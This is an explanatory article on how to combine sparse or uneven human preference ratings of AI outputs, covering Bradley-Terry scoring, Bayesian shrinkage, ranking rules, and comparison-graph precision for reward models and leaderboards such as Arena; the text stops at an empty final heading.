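# Combining human preference ratings when rater counts are uneven or sparse

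## What preference data look like and how rater counts differ

Preference data are records of people's judgments of AI output, such as a verdict on one chatbot answer or on two answers to the same question. Developers and researchers turn thousands or millions of these verdicts into scores. The rater may be a paid annotator or a visitor to a public website, and the item being scored may be a single response, a pair of responses or a whole model. Verdicts are usually spread unevenly. Some responses get several raters and others one, some models appear in hundreds of times as many comparisons as others, and some people vote far more than the rest. Anyone combining the verdicts must decide, explicitly or by default, how to handle this unevenness.

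Raters give their verdicts as ratings or comparisons. A rating places one response on a scale. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs, annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A comparison records which of two responses is better. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, annotators chose a winner or a tie and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. Subtracting one response's rating from the other's converts the ratings into a comparison, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* to make the two datasets comparable. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings because they don't show whether both responses were good or both were bad. However, they don't require raters to agree on what a 4 means, which is why Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose them for a website with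 tens of thousands of untrained voters.

One use of preference data is to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF today as one part of a longer training process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down. Human raters see only a small sample of responses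 and the reward model scores the rest, so a mistake in combining the raters' labels can affect scores on prompts that no rater saw.

The other use is ranking models, and the best-known public ranking is Arena. In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns the models' names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). The project began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and started collecting votes in April 2023. LMSYS, the research collective behind it, gave it a separate website in 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). It then became a company called LMArena. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena,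 2026).

### From verdicts to scores

The same formula serves both uses. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item *i* a score s_i and sets the chance that *i* wins a comparison with *j* at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by setting one item's score to 0.

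On a leaderboard, the items are models, and each has its own score. In reward modeling, the items are responses, and s_i is the number the reward model returns for that prompt and response. Because the same function scores every response, a reward model can score one that nobody has rated. Uneven counts affect the two settings differently. A leaderboard can keep collecting votes on a model until it has thousands, but a training set usually holds only a handful of judgments on any one response, so the reward model must also rely on what it learns from similar responses.

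Analysts usually compute the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable, with no prior assumption about the scores. If *i* won 90 of 100 comparisons with *j*, those results are most probable when P(i beats j) is 0.90, which means a score difference of ln(90/10), or 2.20. With many items, a computer adjusts all the scores together until each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Two models that were never compared directly still get comparable scores if both were compared with the same third model.

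An estimate from a limited number of votes will differ from its long-run value, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference across repeated collections of fresh votes of the same kind. In the example it is 1/√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.33. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many votes. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate.

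Leaderboards report scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Those odds correspond to a difference of ln 10 in the score s, so one unit of s is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena originally used Elo, the chess method, which updates ratings after each game to track players whose strength changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry in December of that year, but Arena kept the point scale. Arena also adds 1000 to every score, which doesn't affect predictions.

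Converting points back into win chances shows how close the top models are. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces Arena's table for the week to 22 November 2026. In that table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 ± 10 points from 4,262 votes, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193. A 7-point lead means voters would prefer the first model in 51% of battles, while a 100-point lead would mean 64%.

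### Four kinds of uneven counts

The number of ratings per item varies between and within datasets. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Arena's text battles have only one vote per pair. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes its video leaderboards, added in August 2025, as the first on which several people could vote on the same two outputs.

The number of comparisons per model varies far more. In a text table that Arena published in autumn 2026, the least-compared model had 819 votes and the most-compared had 194,909. Vote counts also differ between pairs of models, partly by design, because Arena's early sampling concentrated votes on closely matched pairs.

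Votes per rater depend on who does the rating. Chiang and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's HH dataset, an early collection for training helpful and harmless assistants, which averages about 2,370 per person. Arena's average in January 2024 was 2.7. A few very active voters can raise such averages even when many people voted only once.

The number of raters also differs across population groups. In the same Arena data, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Language is only a rough proxy for where voters live or what they want, but a pool this uneven is unlikely to represent the world's AI users. Separate methods exist for correcting this kind of demographic imbalance.

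### Noise and weight

Suppose 2 people rated response A and both liked it, while 100 people rated response B and 90 liked it. Which should score higher?

Plain averages rank A above B, 100% to 90%, even though A's record is much weaker evidence. If only half of all potential raters liked A, two raters picked at random would both like it a quarter of the time, and if only 22% did, both would like it about one time in twenty. B's record rules out much more, because if 80% of potential raters liked B, a random sample of 100 would contain 90 or more likes less than 1% of the time. The textbook standard error for a share, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not show this difference. It is 3 percentage points for B and zero for A, because A's two raters agreed.

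This problem is noise, since a few ratings provide little information about an item. One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each average toward that of typical responses, and moves A's further than B's because A has fewer ratings. B then ranks above A if typical responses please clearly fewer than 90% of raters and the shrinkage is strong enough. Leaderboards have the same problem. Arena's models with the most and the fewest votes happen to have nearly equal scores, at 1,322 ± 3 and 1,321 ± 21 points. Arena lists possible ranks of 250 to 274 for the first and 225 to 295 for the second.

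More votes would settle those cases, but they don't help when the mix of raters differs from the mix of users. Suppose B's 100 raters were 90 programmers and 10 beginners, and that every programmer liked the response and every beginner disliked it. If half the people who will use the product are beginners, B pleases 50% of them, not 90%. Another ten thousand raters in the same nine-to-one mix would give 90% again, now with a tiny standard error. This is a problem of weight, meaning whose votes and which comparisons the total represents, and collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise without correcting it.

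Much of the disagreement between raters seems to reflect taste, so the mix of raters matters much more than it would if they disagreed only by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and over 75% involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, on which reasonable people differ. Errors also played a part in 14% of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. The sorting itself required judgment. Three of the researchers independently labeled 50 examples from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Adding raters measures a split in taste more precisely but does not average it away.

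Pairs of models that are compared more often also get more weight in the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model held perfectly, a model's score would not depend on which opponents it faced, apart from noise. But Bradley-Terry places all models on a single scale, and preferences can be circular. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in 70% of battles. With equal numbers of battles for each pairing, maximum likelihood gives all three the same score. If 80% of the battles are between X and Y, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairings, the same method puts X about 119 points above Y, with Z in between. Ten times as many battles in those proportions would narrow the interval around that gap without changing the gap itself. X's score therefore depends on the mix of opponents, which someone has to choose. Chiang and colleagues make that choice explicit, and by default they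 count every pair of models equally.

A change in data collection can affect both the number of votes and the mix of tasks they cover. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from sessions that start as a direct chat with one model. One in ten of these sessions now turns into a battle between two randomly chosen models. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they also come with longer, harder prompts and more coding. The total therefore represents a somewhat different set of tasks, and Arena told readers to expect slight shifts in scores.

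Five hundred votes from one heavy voter share that person's habits, so they carry less information about people in general than five hundred votes from different people would. A simple total also counts that one person's taste five hundred times. Extra votes reduce the noise from individual habits only if they come from new raters. Another hundred thousand conversations from the 143 people behind the HH dataset would show more precisely what those 143 prefer, but would add little information about anyone else.

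## Pulling averages from few ratings toward a prior

The beta-binomial model gives a formula for how far to shrink each average toward the prior. It can determine whether response A, which both of its raters liked, should rank above response B, which 90 of its 100 raters liked.

### The beta-binomial estimate

Let p be a response's true approval rate, the share of all potential raters who would like it. Before seeing any ratings, the analyst describes the plausible values of p with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). This is the prior. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b concentrates it more tightly around that mean. If k of n independent raters like the response, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives p^(a+k−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−k−1). The product is another beta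 distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Statisticians call it the posterior, and its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* likes and *b* dislikes. With a Beta(6,4) prior, which adds six likes and four dislikes, A's estimate is 8/12, or 0.667, and B's is 96/110, or 0.873, so B now ranks first.

The same estimate is a weighted average of the observed share k/n, with weight n/(n + a + b), and the prior mean, which gets the rest. A's two ratings get 17% of the weight in A's estimate, while B's hundred ratings get 91% in B's. The posterior standard deviation is 0.13 for A and 0.03 for B, whereas the textbook standard error for A was zero.

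For ratings on a scale, analysts usually replace the beta distribution with a normal one. Suppose the true averages of different items are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and an item's observed average Y differs from its true average by normal noise with variance σ². The posterior mean is then

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (Y − μ)

If a single rating has variance v, the average of n ratings has noise variance v/n, and the weight on the data becomes n/(n + v/τ²). Like a + b, the ratio v/τ² is therefore the number of ratings that the prior counts for. Suppose scores from different raters for the same response have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, and the true averages of responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 around a mean of 3.5. The prior then counts for four ratings, so a response with a single rating of 5 gets an estimate of 3.8, and one with sixteen ratings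 averaging 4.5 gets 4.3.

### Estimating the prior from the data

Empirical Bayes methods estimate a and b from the whole collection of items rather than leaving them to judgment. Observed averages vary more than true rates because noise adds to the spread. If the true rates followed Beta(6,4) and every response had ten ratings, the observed averages would have a variance of about 0.044, half from real differences between responses and half from noise. The analyst can estimate the noise from disagreement among raters of the same response, then subtract it to find the variance due to real differences. Alternatively, maximum likelihood finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable.

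Both approaches need repeated ratings of at least some items. With exactly one rating per response, we can estimate the prior mean but not a + b. If every response pleases 60% of raters, the data look the same as if 60% of responses please everyone and the rest please no one. Averages should be shrunk completely to the prior mean in the first case and not at all in the second. Choosing the amount of shrinkage for datasets with a single vote per item therefore requires outside information about how much items differ.

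The prior's fitted values can decide which item ranks first. *how not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an item that 5 of 5 people liked with one that 40 of 50 liked. Under a Beta(6,4) prior, the item with 50 ratings leads, 0.767 to 0.733. If most items are very good, as under Beta(9,1), the item with 5 ratings leads, 0.933 to 0.817. It also leads under Beta(0.6,0.4), which has the same 60% mean as Beta(6,4) but describes a collection where most items are liked by nearly everyone or disliked by nearly everyone. A fixed formula that doesn't take the rest of the collection into account gives the same order in all three cases.

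### What shrinkage guarantees

One argument for shrinkage doesn't depend on any prior being true. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that beats raw averages on total squared error, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, present a version that shrinks toward the average of all the items. For m items whose observed values X_i have equal, known noise variance, scaled to 1, the estimate is

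X̄ + (1 − (m − 3)/V) × (X_i − X̄)

where X̄ is the mean of the observed values and V is the sum of their squared deviations from it. If the values are spread much more widely than noise would explain, V is large and the estimates barely move. Efron and Morris also derive this formula as an empirical Bayes estimate, in which (m − 3)/V estimates the share of the observed variance that is noise. Many later empirical Bayes methods extend the same idea to items with unequal amounts of data.

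Efron and Morris tested the formula on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict his batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. The formula kept 21% of each player's deviation from the group mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 with raw averages to 5.01 with shrinkage. For 15 of the 18 players, the shrunken estimate was closer than the raw average to the later result.

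Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 afterward, but the formula estimated .290. His earlier seasons showed that he was an exceptional hitter, and the formula pulled his estimate toward the average of players he did not resemble. The guarantee covers only expected total error. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for a single item can be up to about m/4 times that of its raw average. They also describe a compromise that limits how far any estimate may move. One version keeps 80% of the reduction in total error and estimates .351 for Clemente. Shrinkage can likewise underrate an excellent response with few ratings, because it lowers the average error by treating unusual items as more ordinary than some of them are.

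Every player in the batting example had the same number of at-bats, so shrinkage left their order unchanged. When counts are unequal, shrinkage can change the order. Efron and Morris applied a version that allows unequal variances to infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to the rate expected given the ages of each city's residents. The city with the highest observed rate, 0.293, had a standard error of 0.304. Its estimate fell to 0.035, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest observed rate, 0.214, had a standard error of 0.039, and its estimate of 0.192 put it first.

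### The winner's curse

Rarely rated items reach the top of a raw ranking even if they are no better than the rest. Suppose every response in a collection has a true approval rate of 0.6. Three independent raters will all like a given response with probability 0.6³, so 21.6% of responses with three ratings will have a perfect score. For responses with fifty ratings, the probability is 0.6⁵⁰, or less than one in a hundred billion. In a collection with 10,000 responses of each kind, about 2,160 of those with three ratings would score 100%, while only about 22 of those with fifty would reach even 80%. A developer who picked the top 1,000 by raw average as training examples would get only responses with three ratings, all of which had perfect scores by chance.

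The same pattern appears in real data. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2013) examines free throws by the 461 NBA players who attempted at least one in the 2013–14 season. The 13 players with perfect records had a median of 4 attempts, compared with 82 for the whole league. The league made 75.6% of its free throws, so an average player would make four in a row about a third of the time.

Equal rating counts reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the top-ranked item has usually been lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on benchmarks that give every AI model the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to that score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller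 than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated contribution of luck to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

Shrinkage can correct this excess. If the prior is right, items with a posterior mean of 0.8 have true rates that average 0.8, even after an analyst picks out the top-ranked ones. Xu and colleagues correct the excess without a prior. They repeatedly draw random samples of tasks, rank the models again on each sample, and measure how much the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess to the size of the full benchmark and subtract it. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

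### Choosing a ranking rule

The posterior mean is one way to turn ratings into a ranking. Another is to rank by a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate that penalizes uncertainty. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends the lower end of an interval that Edwin Wilson devised in 1927. For an observed share p̂ from n ratings, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

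with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives the lowest true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. This avoids the zero standard error for unanimous ratings. A's lower bound is 0.34 and B's is 0.83. The interval also involves some shrinkage of its own, since its midpoint is close to the share that would result from adding two likes and two dislikes. That pull is always toward 50%, whatever the other items look like.

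A third option is to rank items by their probability of being the best, or among the best. The table compares the rules for five responses, using the Beta(6,4) prior where a rule needs one. Under this prior, just under 1% of responses have a true approval rate above 90%, so the last column is roughly each response's chance of being in the top 1%.

| Likes / ratings | Raw average | Posterior mean | Wilson lower bound | Chance that true rate exceeds 90% |
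|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 100 | 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 80 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.782 | 0.71 | 0.02% |
| 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 0.733 | 0.57 | 4% |
| 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.34 | 2% |
| 0 / 0 | none | 0.600 | 0 by convention | 0.8% |

The posterior mean is suitable for choosing a response to use right away, because the response with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected approval. A new response starts at its group's average. Analysts also use posterior means as inputs to other methods, such as smoothed labels for training a reward model. For comparisons, a prior on Bradley-Terry scores similarly pulls estimates based on little data toward the prior.

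A lower bound suits decisions in which promoting a bad item is worse than overlooking a good one, such as compiling a public list of recommended answers. *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) derives a related rule. If ranking an item too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low by the same amount, the best score is the value that the true rate has a 1/(1 + L) chance of falling below. With L = 5 and a prior that treats all approval rates as equally likely, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.86. An unrated item has an expected approval rate of 50% under this prior, but it scores 0.17 because the rule gives more weight to the harm of ranking an item too high.

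That caution can keep new items hidden. If people mostly rate what appears near the top, an item that starts at the bottom may never get enough ratings to rise. A comment under the LessWrong post describes lower bounds as treating every item as "guilty until proven innocent." Another commenter points out that a site seeking the most upvotes in the long run should show some new posts, because they may turn out to be very good. This calls for something closer to an upper bound than a lower one.

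Ranking by the probability of being among the best suits a search for exceptional items, especially if further testing will follow. In the table, the response with 5 likes from 5 ratings ranks below the one with 80 likes from 100 on both the posterior mean and the lower bound. But the response with 5 likes is far more likely to have a true rate above 90%, and so is a response with no ratings, because 100 ratings have almost ruled out a rate that high for the 80% response.

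Henderson and Newton prove, for a broad class of models, that ranking by this kind of probability gives the largest expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one. The threshold has to match the length of the list. For a top-10% list, it is the value that only 10% of items exceed. Their method combines the results for all list lengths into a single ranking. They find that raw averages put too many items with little data at the top, while posterior means favor items with a lot of data. Halfway through the basketball season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his free throws. Their method ranked him second, and the posterior mean ranked him twelfth. He finished with the best percentage among players who met ESPN's minimum of 125 successful free throws.

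Ranking by the probability of exceeding a threshold can fail to identify the best items when the threshold is low. Gu and Koenker's *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) gives an example in which ranking by the probability of any positive effect performs poorly at finding the largest effects. Ranking responses by the probability that more than half of raters like them would barely separate a response liked by 80 of 100 raters from one liked by 90 of 100, because both are almost certain to exceed one half.

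Requiring a minimum number of ratings is a simpler safeguard, but it discards information. ESPN's minimum excluded Ray Allen in the same season, despite his excellent record of 105 free throws made in 116 attempts. If all items have the same number of ratings and the same prior, every rule in the table gives the same order.

### When the prior or the counts mislead

Shrinkage toward the average of the wrong group can do more harm than good. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, used the first half of the 2005 baseball season to predict the second half for hundreds of players. Pitchers, whose teams don't value them for their hitting, averaged .153 in the first half, while other players averaged .255. A single prior would pull the estimate for a typical pitcher up and the estimate for a typical other player down. Brown found that separate group averages predicted much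 better than one overall average. Within each group, none of the shrinkage methods clearly beat predicting the group's average for every member.

AI responses could similarly have separate priors for coding questions and poems, or for different languages, if typical approval differs between them. Each group still needs enough items to estimate its prior. Grouping can also favor some items. For example, a prior based on a developer's earlier models would give a new model from a successful developer a head start over an equally good model from an unknown one. A prior taken from a reward model's prediction would bring that model's mistakes into the adjusted averages, particularly for responses with few ratings.

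The standard empirical Bayes methods also assume that the amount of data on an item is unrelated to its true value. This assumption fails for Brown's players because better hitters bat more often. Across all players, raw averages predicted worst. Predicting the overall average for everyone reduced squared error by 15% relative to raw averages, and the best shrinkage method reduced it by 49%. A common version that fits a normal prior by maximum likelihood reduced it by only 10%. This version gave most weight to players with many at-bats when estimating how much ability varied. Those players were better and more alike than the rest, so the method underestimated the variation and shrank almost everyone to nearly the same value.

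Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found that selecting items by standard shrinkage estimates can give worse results than selecting them by raw averages. The data are estimates of how well children from low-income families do as adults, by the US neighborhood where they grew up. Neighborhoods with few such children have noisier estimates but tend to have better outcomes. Standard shrinkage pulls their estimates strongly toward the overall average, which is too low for them. For a few of the 15 outcome measures, picking neighborhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than picking them by the raw ones. Chen instead estimates the typical true value and the spread around it separately for each level of precision, then shrinks toward that value. In simulations based on these data, this method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in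 squared error on every measure, while standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% on some.

The same correction could change A's estimate. Suppose responses with only two or three ratings have an average true approval of 80%, perhaps because they come from a newer and better model. A prior with that mean, still worth ten ratings, would be Beta(8,2), and it would raise A's estimate from 0.667 to 0.833. Analysts can check for this problem by plotting average approval against the number of ratings before fitting a single prior.

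Whether the beta-binomial estimate is valid depends partly on why the counts differ. If a developer requests more ratings only when the first two raters disagree, the responses with more ratings will be more controversial. The estimate is still valid if the prior is right, because the count adds no information about the response beyond the recorded votes. The estimate can be unreliable if the count depends on something the votes don't record. Miller (2009) notes that many people who find an item mediocre won't bother to rate it. If a chatbot collects optional likes and dislikes, an answer with 9 likes and 1 dislike from 10 readers is very different from one with the same votes from 1,000 readers, but the beta-binomial formula gives both the same estimate unless the analyst also uses the number of views.

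An informative prior can also make an estimate measure something slightly different from what was intended. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest using results from related systems, such as an older version of the same AI model, as a prior. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, tested another source for the prior. They had 20 models answer each question in four olympiad-style math benchmarks 80 times, with some randomness in how the models produced their answers. They ranked the models by their averages over all 80 attempts and used this as the reference ranking. They tried to recover that ranking from one attempt per question, with and without a prior. The prior came from one extra answer to each question, produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word or word fragment.

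These data are marks for correct answers rather than human ratings, but they isolate the effect of the prior, because a uniform prior doesn't change the order of the raw averages when counts are equal. The greedy prior made the one-attempt rankings more stable, reducing the standard deviation of their agreement with the reference by 16% to 52%. Average agreement, where 1 means an identical order, rose by 0.008 to 0.049 on three benchmarks but fell by 0.022 on HMMT'25, the hardest of the four. It also fell, from 0.865 to 0.786, when the researchers pooled all four benchmarks.

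The prior did harm on HMMT'25, where the models' greedy and random rankings matched least. Hariri and colleagues interpret this as shrinkage toward the greedy ranking, which helps only if that ranking resembles the ranking of interest. Four benchmarks are too few to establish how close the match must be. The researchers recommend checking it on a small pilot sample before using the prior, and otherwise starting from a uniform prior.

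## Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to sparse comparisons

An item has a raw average as soon as one person rates it, but with few comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of its Bradley-Terry score may be infinite. Suppose a new model has won all 3 of its comparisons, each against an established model with a score of 0. If the new model's score is s, the probability of three wins is 1/(1 + e^(−s))³, which is 0.68 at s = 2, 0.98 at s = 5 and 0.9999 at s = 10. This probability keeps rising as s increases, so the estimate is infinite, even though a model exactly as good as these opponents would win all three comparisons one time in eight.

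### Ford's condition

In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. proved that finite, unique Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. A chain from A to D might consist of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating D. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives an equivalent condition: however we split the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other.

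The new model fails this test because nothing has beaten it, so no chain of wins leads to it. One loss to an established model would fix this. With 3 wins in 4 comparisons, the estimate is ln 3, or 191 points above the opponents.

The same problem can affect whole groups of models. If five new models won every comparison with older models, the estimated gap between the groups would be infinite, even if each new model had lost to another new one. If no new model had been compared with an older one, the gap would be undefined, and more votes within each group wouldn't change that. Either failure may go unnoticed because an optimizer that stops after a set number of steps still returns finite scores, but the size of the gap then depends on when it stopped.

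Some sparse designs violate Ford's condition whatever the results. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that ranks N candidate responses with N − 1 judgments, so 10 candidates need 9 judgments instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The method picks random pairs that form a tree, a network that connects all the candidates without loops. With one judgment per link and no loops, no chain of wins can lead from the loser of a judgment back to the winner, so Ford's condition always fails. The method therefore needs more than maximum likelihood to produce scores.

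### Adding a prior

The usual remedy is a prior on the scores, which shrinks them as the beta prior shrank approval rates. Suppose each score has a Gaussian (normal) prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If a new model has won w of n comparisons against opponents fixed at 0, its most probable score solves

w − n/(1 + e^(−s)) = s/τ²

The left side is the number of wins beyond what the score predicts, and the right side is the pull of the prior. For 3 wins in 3 comparisons, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a score of about 0.88, or 153 points. A standard deviation of 3 gives about 2.35, or 408 points, and a standard deviation of 10 gives 737 points. These scores come from the same votes and differ only because each prior makes a different assumption about how much models differ.

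The table shows how quickly that assumption stops mattering. All scores are in points above the opponents.

| Wins / comparisons | Maximum likelihood | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | infinite | 153 | 408 |
| 3 / 4 | 191 | 88 | 167 |
| 30 / 40 | 191 | 169 | 188 |
| 300 / 400 | 191 | 188 | 191 |

The prior largely determines the score when there are only three or four votes, but with 400 votes the scores under the two priors differ by 3 points. Even with a prior, a score based on few votes remains uncertain. After three wins, the posterior standard deviation is roughly 136 points under the narrower prior and 294 under the wider one.

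Unlike a shrunken average, the estimate also depends on which opponents the model beat. With a prior standard deviation of 1, three wins over opponents with a score of 2 (347 points above average) would give the new model 298 points. Three wins over opponents with a score of −2 would give it only 48 points, because an average model would usually win those comparisons too.

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judges priors for rating sports teams by four requirements. A prior should treat all teams alike, because favoring some in advance would be unfair; treat winning and losing symmetrically; be a proper probability distribution; and stay the same for the remaining teams when one team drops out. Independent Gaussian priors with a common mean and variance meet all four. A flat prior, under which every score is equally plausible, is not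 a proper distribution. The most probable scores under it are the maximum likelihood scores, so Ford's condition applies again.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017) describes one way to choose the prior's width, which is to start with a prior on each team's chance of beating an imaginary team with a score of 0. If all chances from 0% to 100% are equally plausible, the prior on the score resembles a Gaussian with variance 3.3, which is a standard deviation of about 1.8, or 315 points. This uniform prior on the chance of winning has the same effect as giving every team one win and one loss against the imaginary team. The new model's record of 3 wins and no losses becomes 4 wins and 1 loss, and its estimate is ln 4, or 241 points. Analysts can also estimate the width from the spread of scores among models with many votes, as in empirical Bayes.

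Machine learning software usually calls this prior a ridge penalty. It subtracts λ times the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood, with λ = 1/(2τ²), where τ is the prior's standard deviation. A τ of 1 gives a λ of 0.5, and a τ of 3 gives about 0.056. Arena penalizes large coefficients in an extended version of its Bradley-Terry model, partly to prevent overfitting. A given λ corresponds to a fixed prior only if the software sums the log-likelihood over all comparisons. Some software averages it instead, so the same λ corresponds to a narrower prior as the dataset grows, and the penalty's influence doesn't fade as votes accumulate.

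A prior also produces scores when groups of models have never been compared with each other, but these scores can be badly misleading. With a common Gaussian prior centered on 0, the most probable scores in each unconnected group add up to 0. Two groups therefore get the same average score, even if every model in one is far better than every model in the other. This problem isn't visible in the combined ranking, so analysts need to check that comparisons link all the models before fitting the scores.

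### Effective resistance

If the comparisons meet Ford's condition, the scores are finite but may still be very imprecise. The comparison graph, in which points are items and links are comparisons between them, shows where the imprecision comes from.

If one item beats another with probability p, a single comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about their score difference. The variance of the estimated difference after n such comparisons is about 1/(n × p(1 − p)), the square of the standard error used earlier. An even matchup provides 0.25 units per comparison, while a matchup that the favorite wins 95% of the time provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

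Most pairs on a leaderboard are also connected through other models. We can combine the direct and indirect evidence by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each link is a wire with resistance 1/(n × p(1 − p)). The effective resistance between two items is the voltage difference when one unit of current enters at one item and leaves at the other. It is approximately the variance of their estimated score difference. Yanxi Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, gives the rules for calculating it. Resistances along a single path add up. For separate parallel paths, we add the reciprocals of their resistances and take the reciprocal of the total.

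Three evenly matched models, A, B and C, might have 1,000 comparisons between A and B, 10 between B and C, and none between A and C. The A-B link then has a resistance of 1/250, or 0.004, and the B-C link has a resistance of 1/2.5, or 0.4. The effective resistance between A and C is 0.404, so the standard error of their score difference is √0.404, or about 0.64 in log-odds, which is about 110 Elo points. Another 1,000 A-B comparisons would lower the effective resistance only to 0.402, leaving the standard error at about 110 points. Ten direct comparisons between A and C would instead add a second path with resistance 0.4, lowering the effective resistance to 0.201 and the standard error to about 78 points. Ten more B-C comparisons would help almost as much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few comparisons involving C.

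When many paths in the comparison graph connect two models, indirect evidence can far outweigh direct evidence. Suppose 100 evenly matched models each meet every other model once. The one direct vote between any two of them would, on its own, give a standard error of 347 points for the difference in their scores. Adding the indirect comparisons through the other 98 models reduces the standard error to 49 points, and the direct vote then supplies only 2% of the information.

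Comparisons between models at opposite ends of a long chain are much less precise. If ten successive generations of models each had 1,000 comparisons with the next generation and none with any other, the standard error would be 11 points between neighbors and 33 between the first generation and the last. A leaderboard that retires old models has some of this structure, since new models are never compared with the retired ones. Yanxi Chen studies items arranged in a line, where each can be compared only with those within r places of it. Comparing distant items is nearly as easy as comparing neighbors once r is at least of the order of the square root of the number of items. For 400 models, this suggests an r of about 20, though the result holds only up to a constant factor.

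A better method of fitting scores does little to make up for a weak link between models. Yanxi Chen proves that, given enough comparisons, maximum likelihood comes close to the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can have. The remaining gap depends on how lopsided the compared matchups are and on some residual terms. To estimate a poorly connected model more precisely, analysts need more votes or further assumptions, such as a prior.

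### How uneven a graph can be

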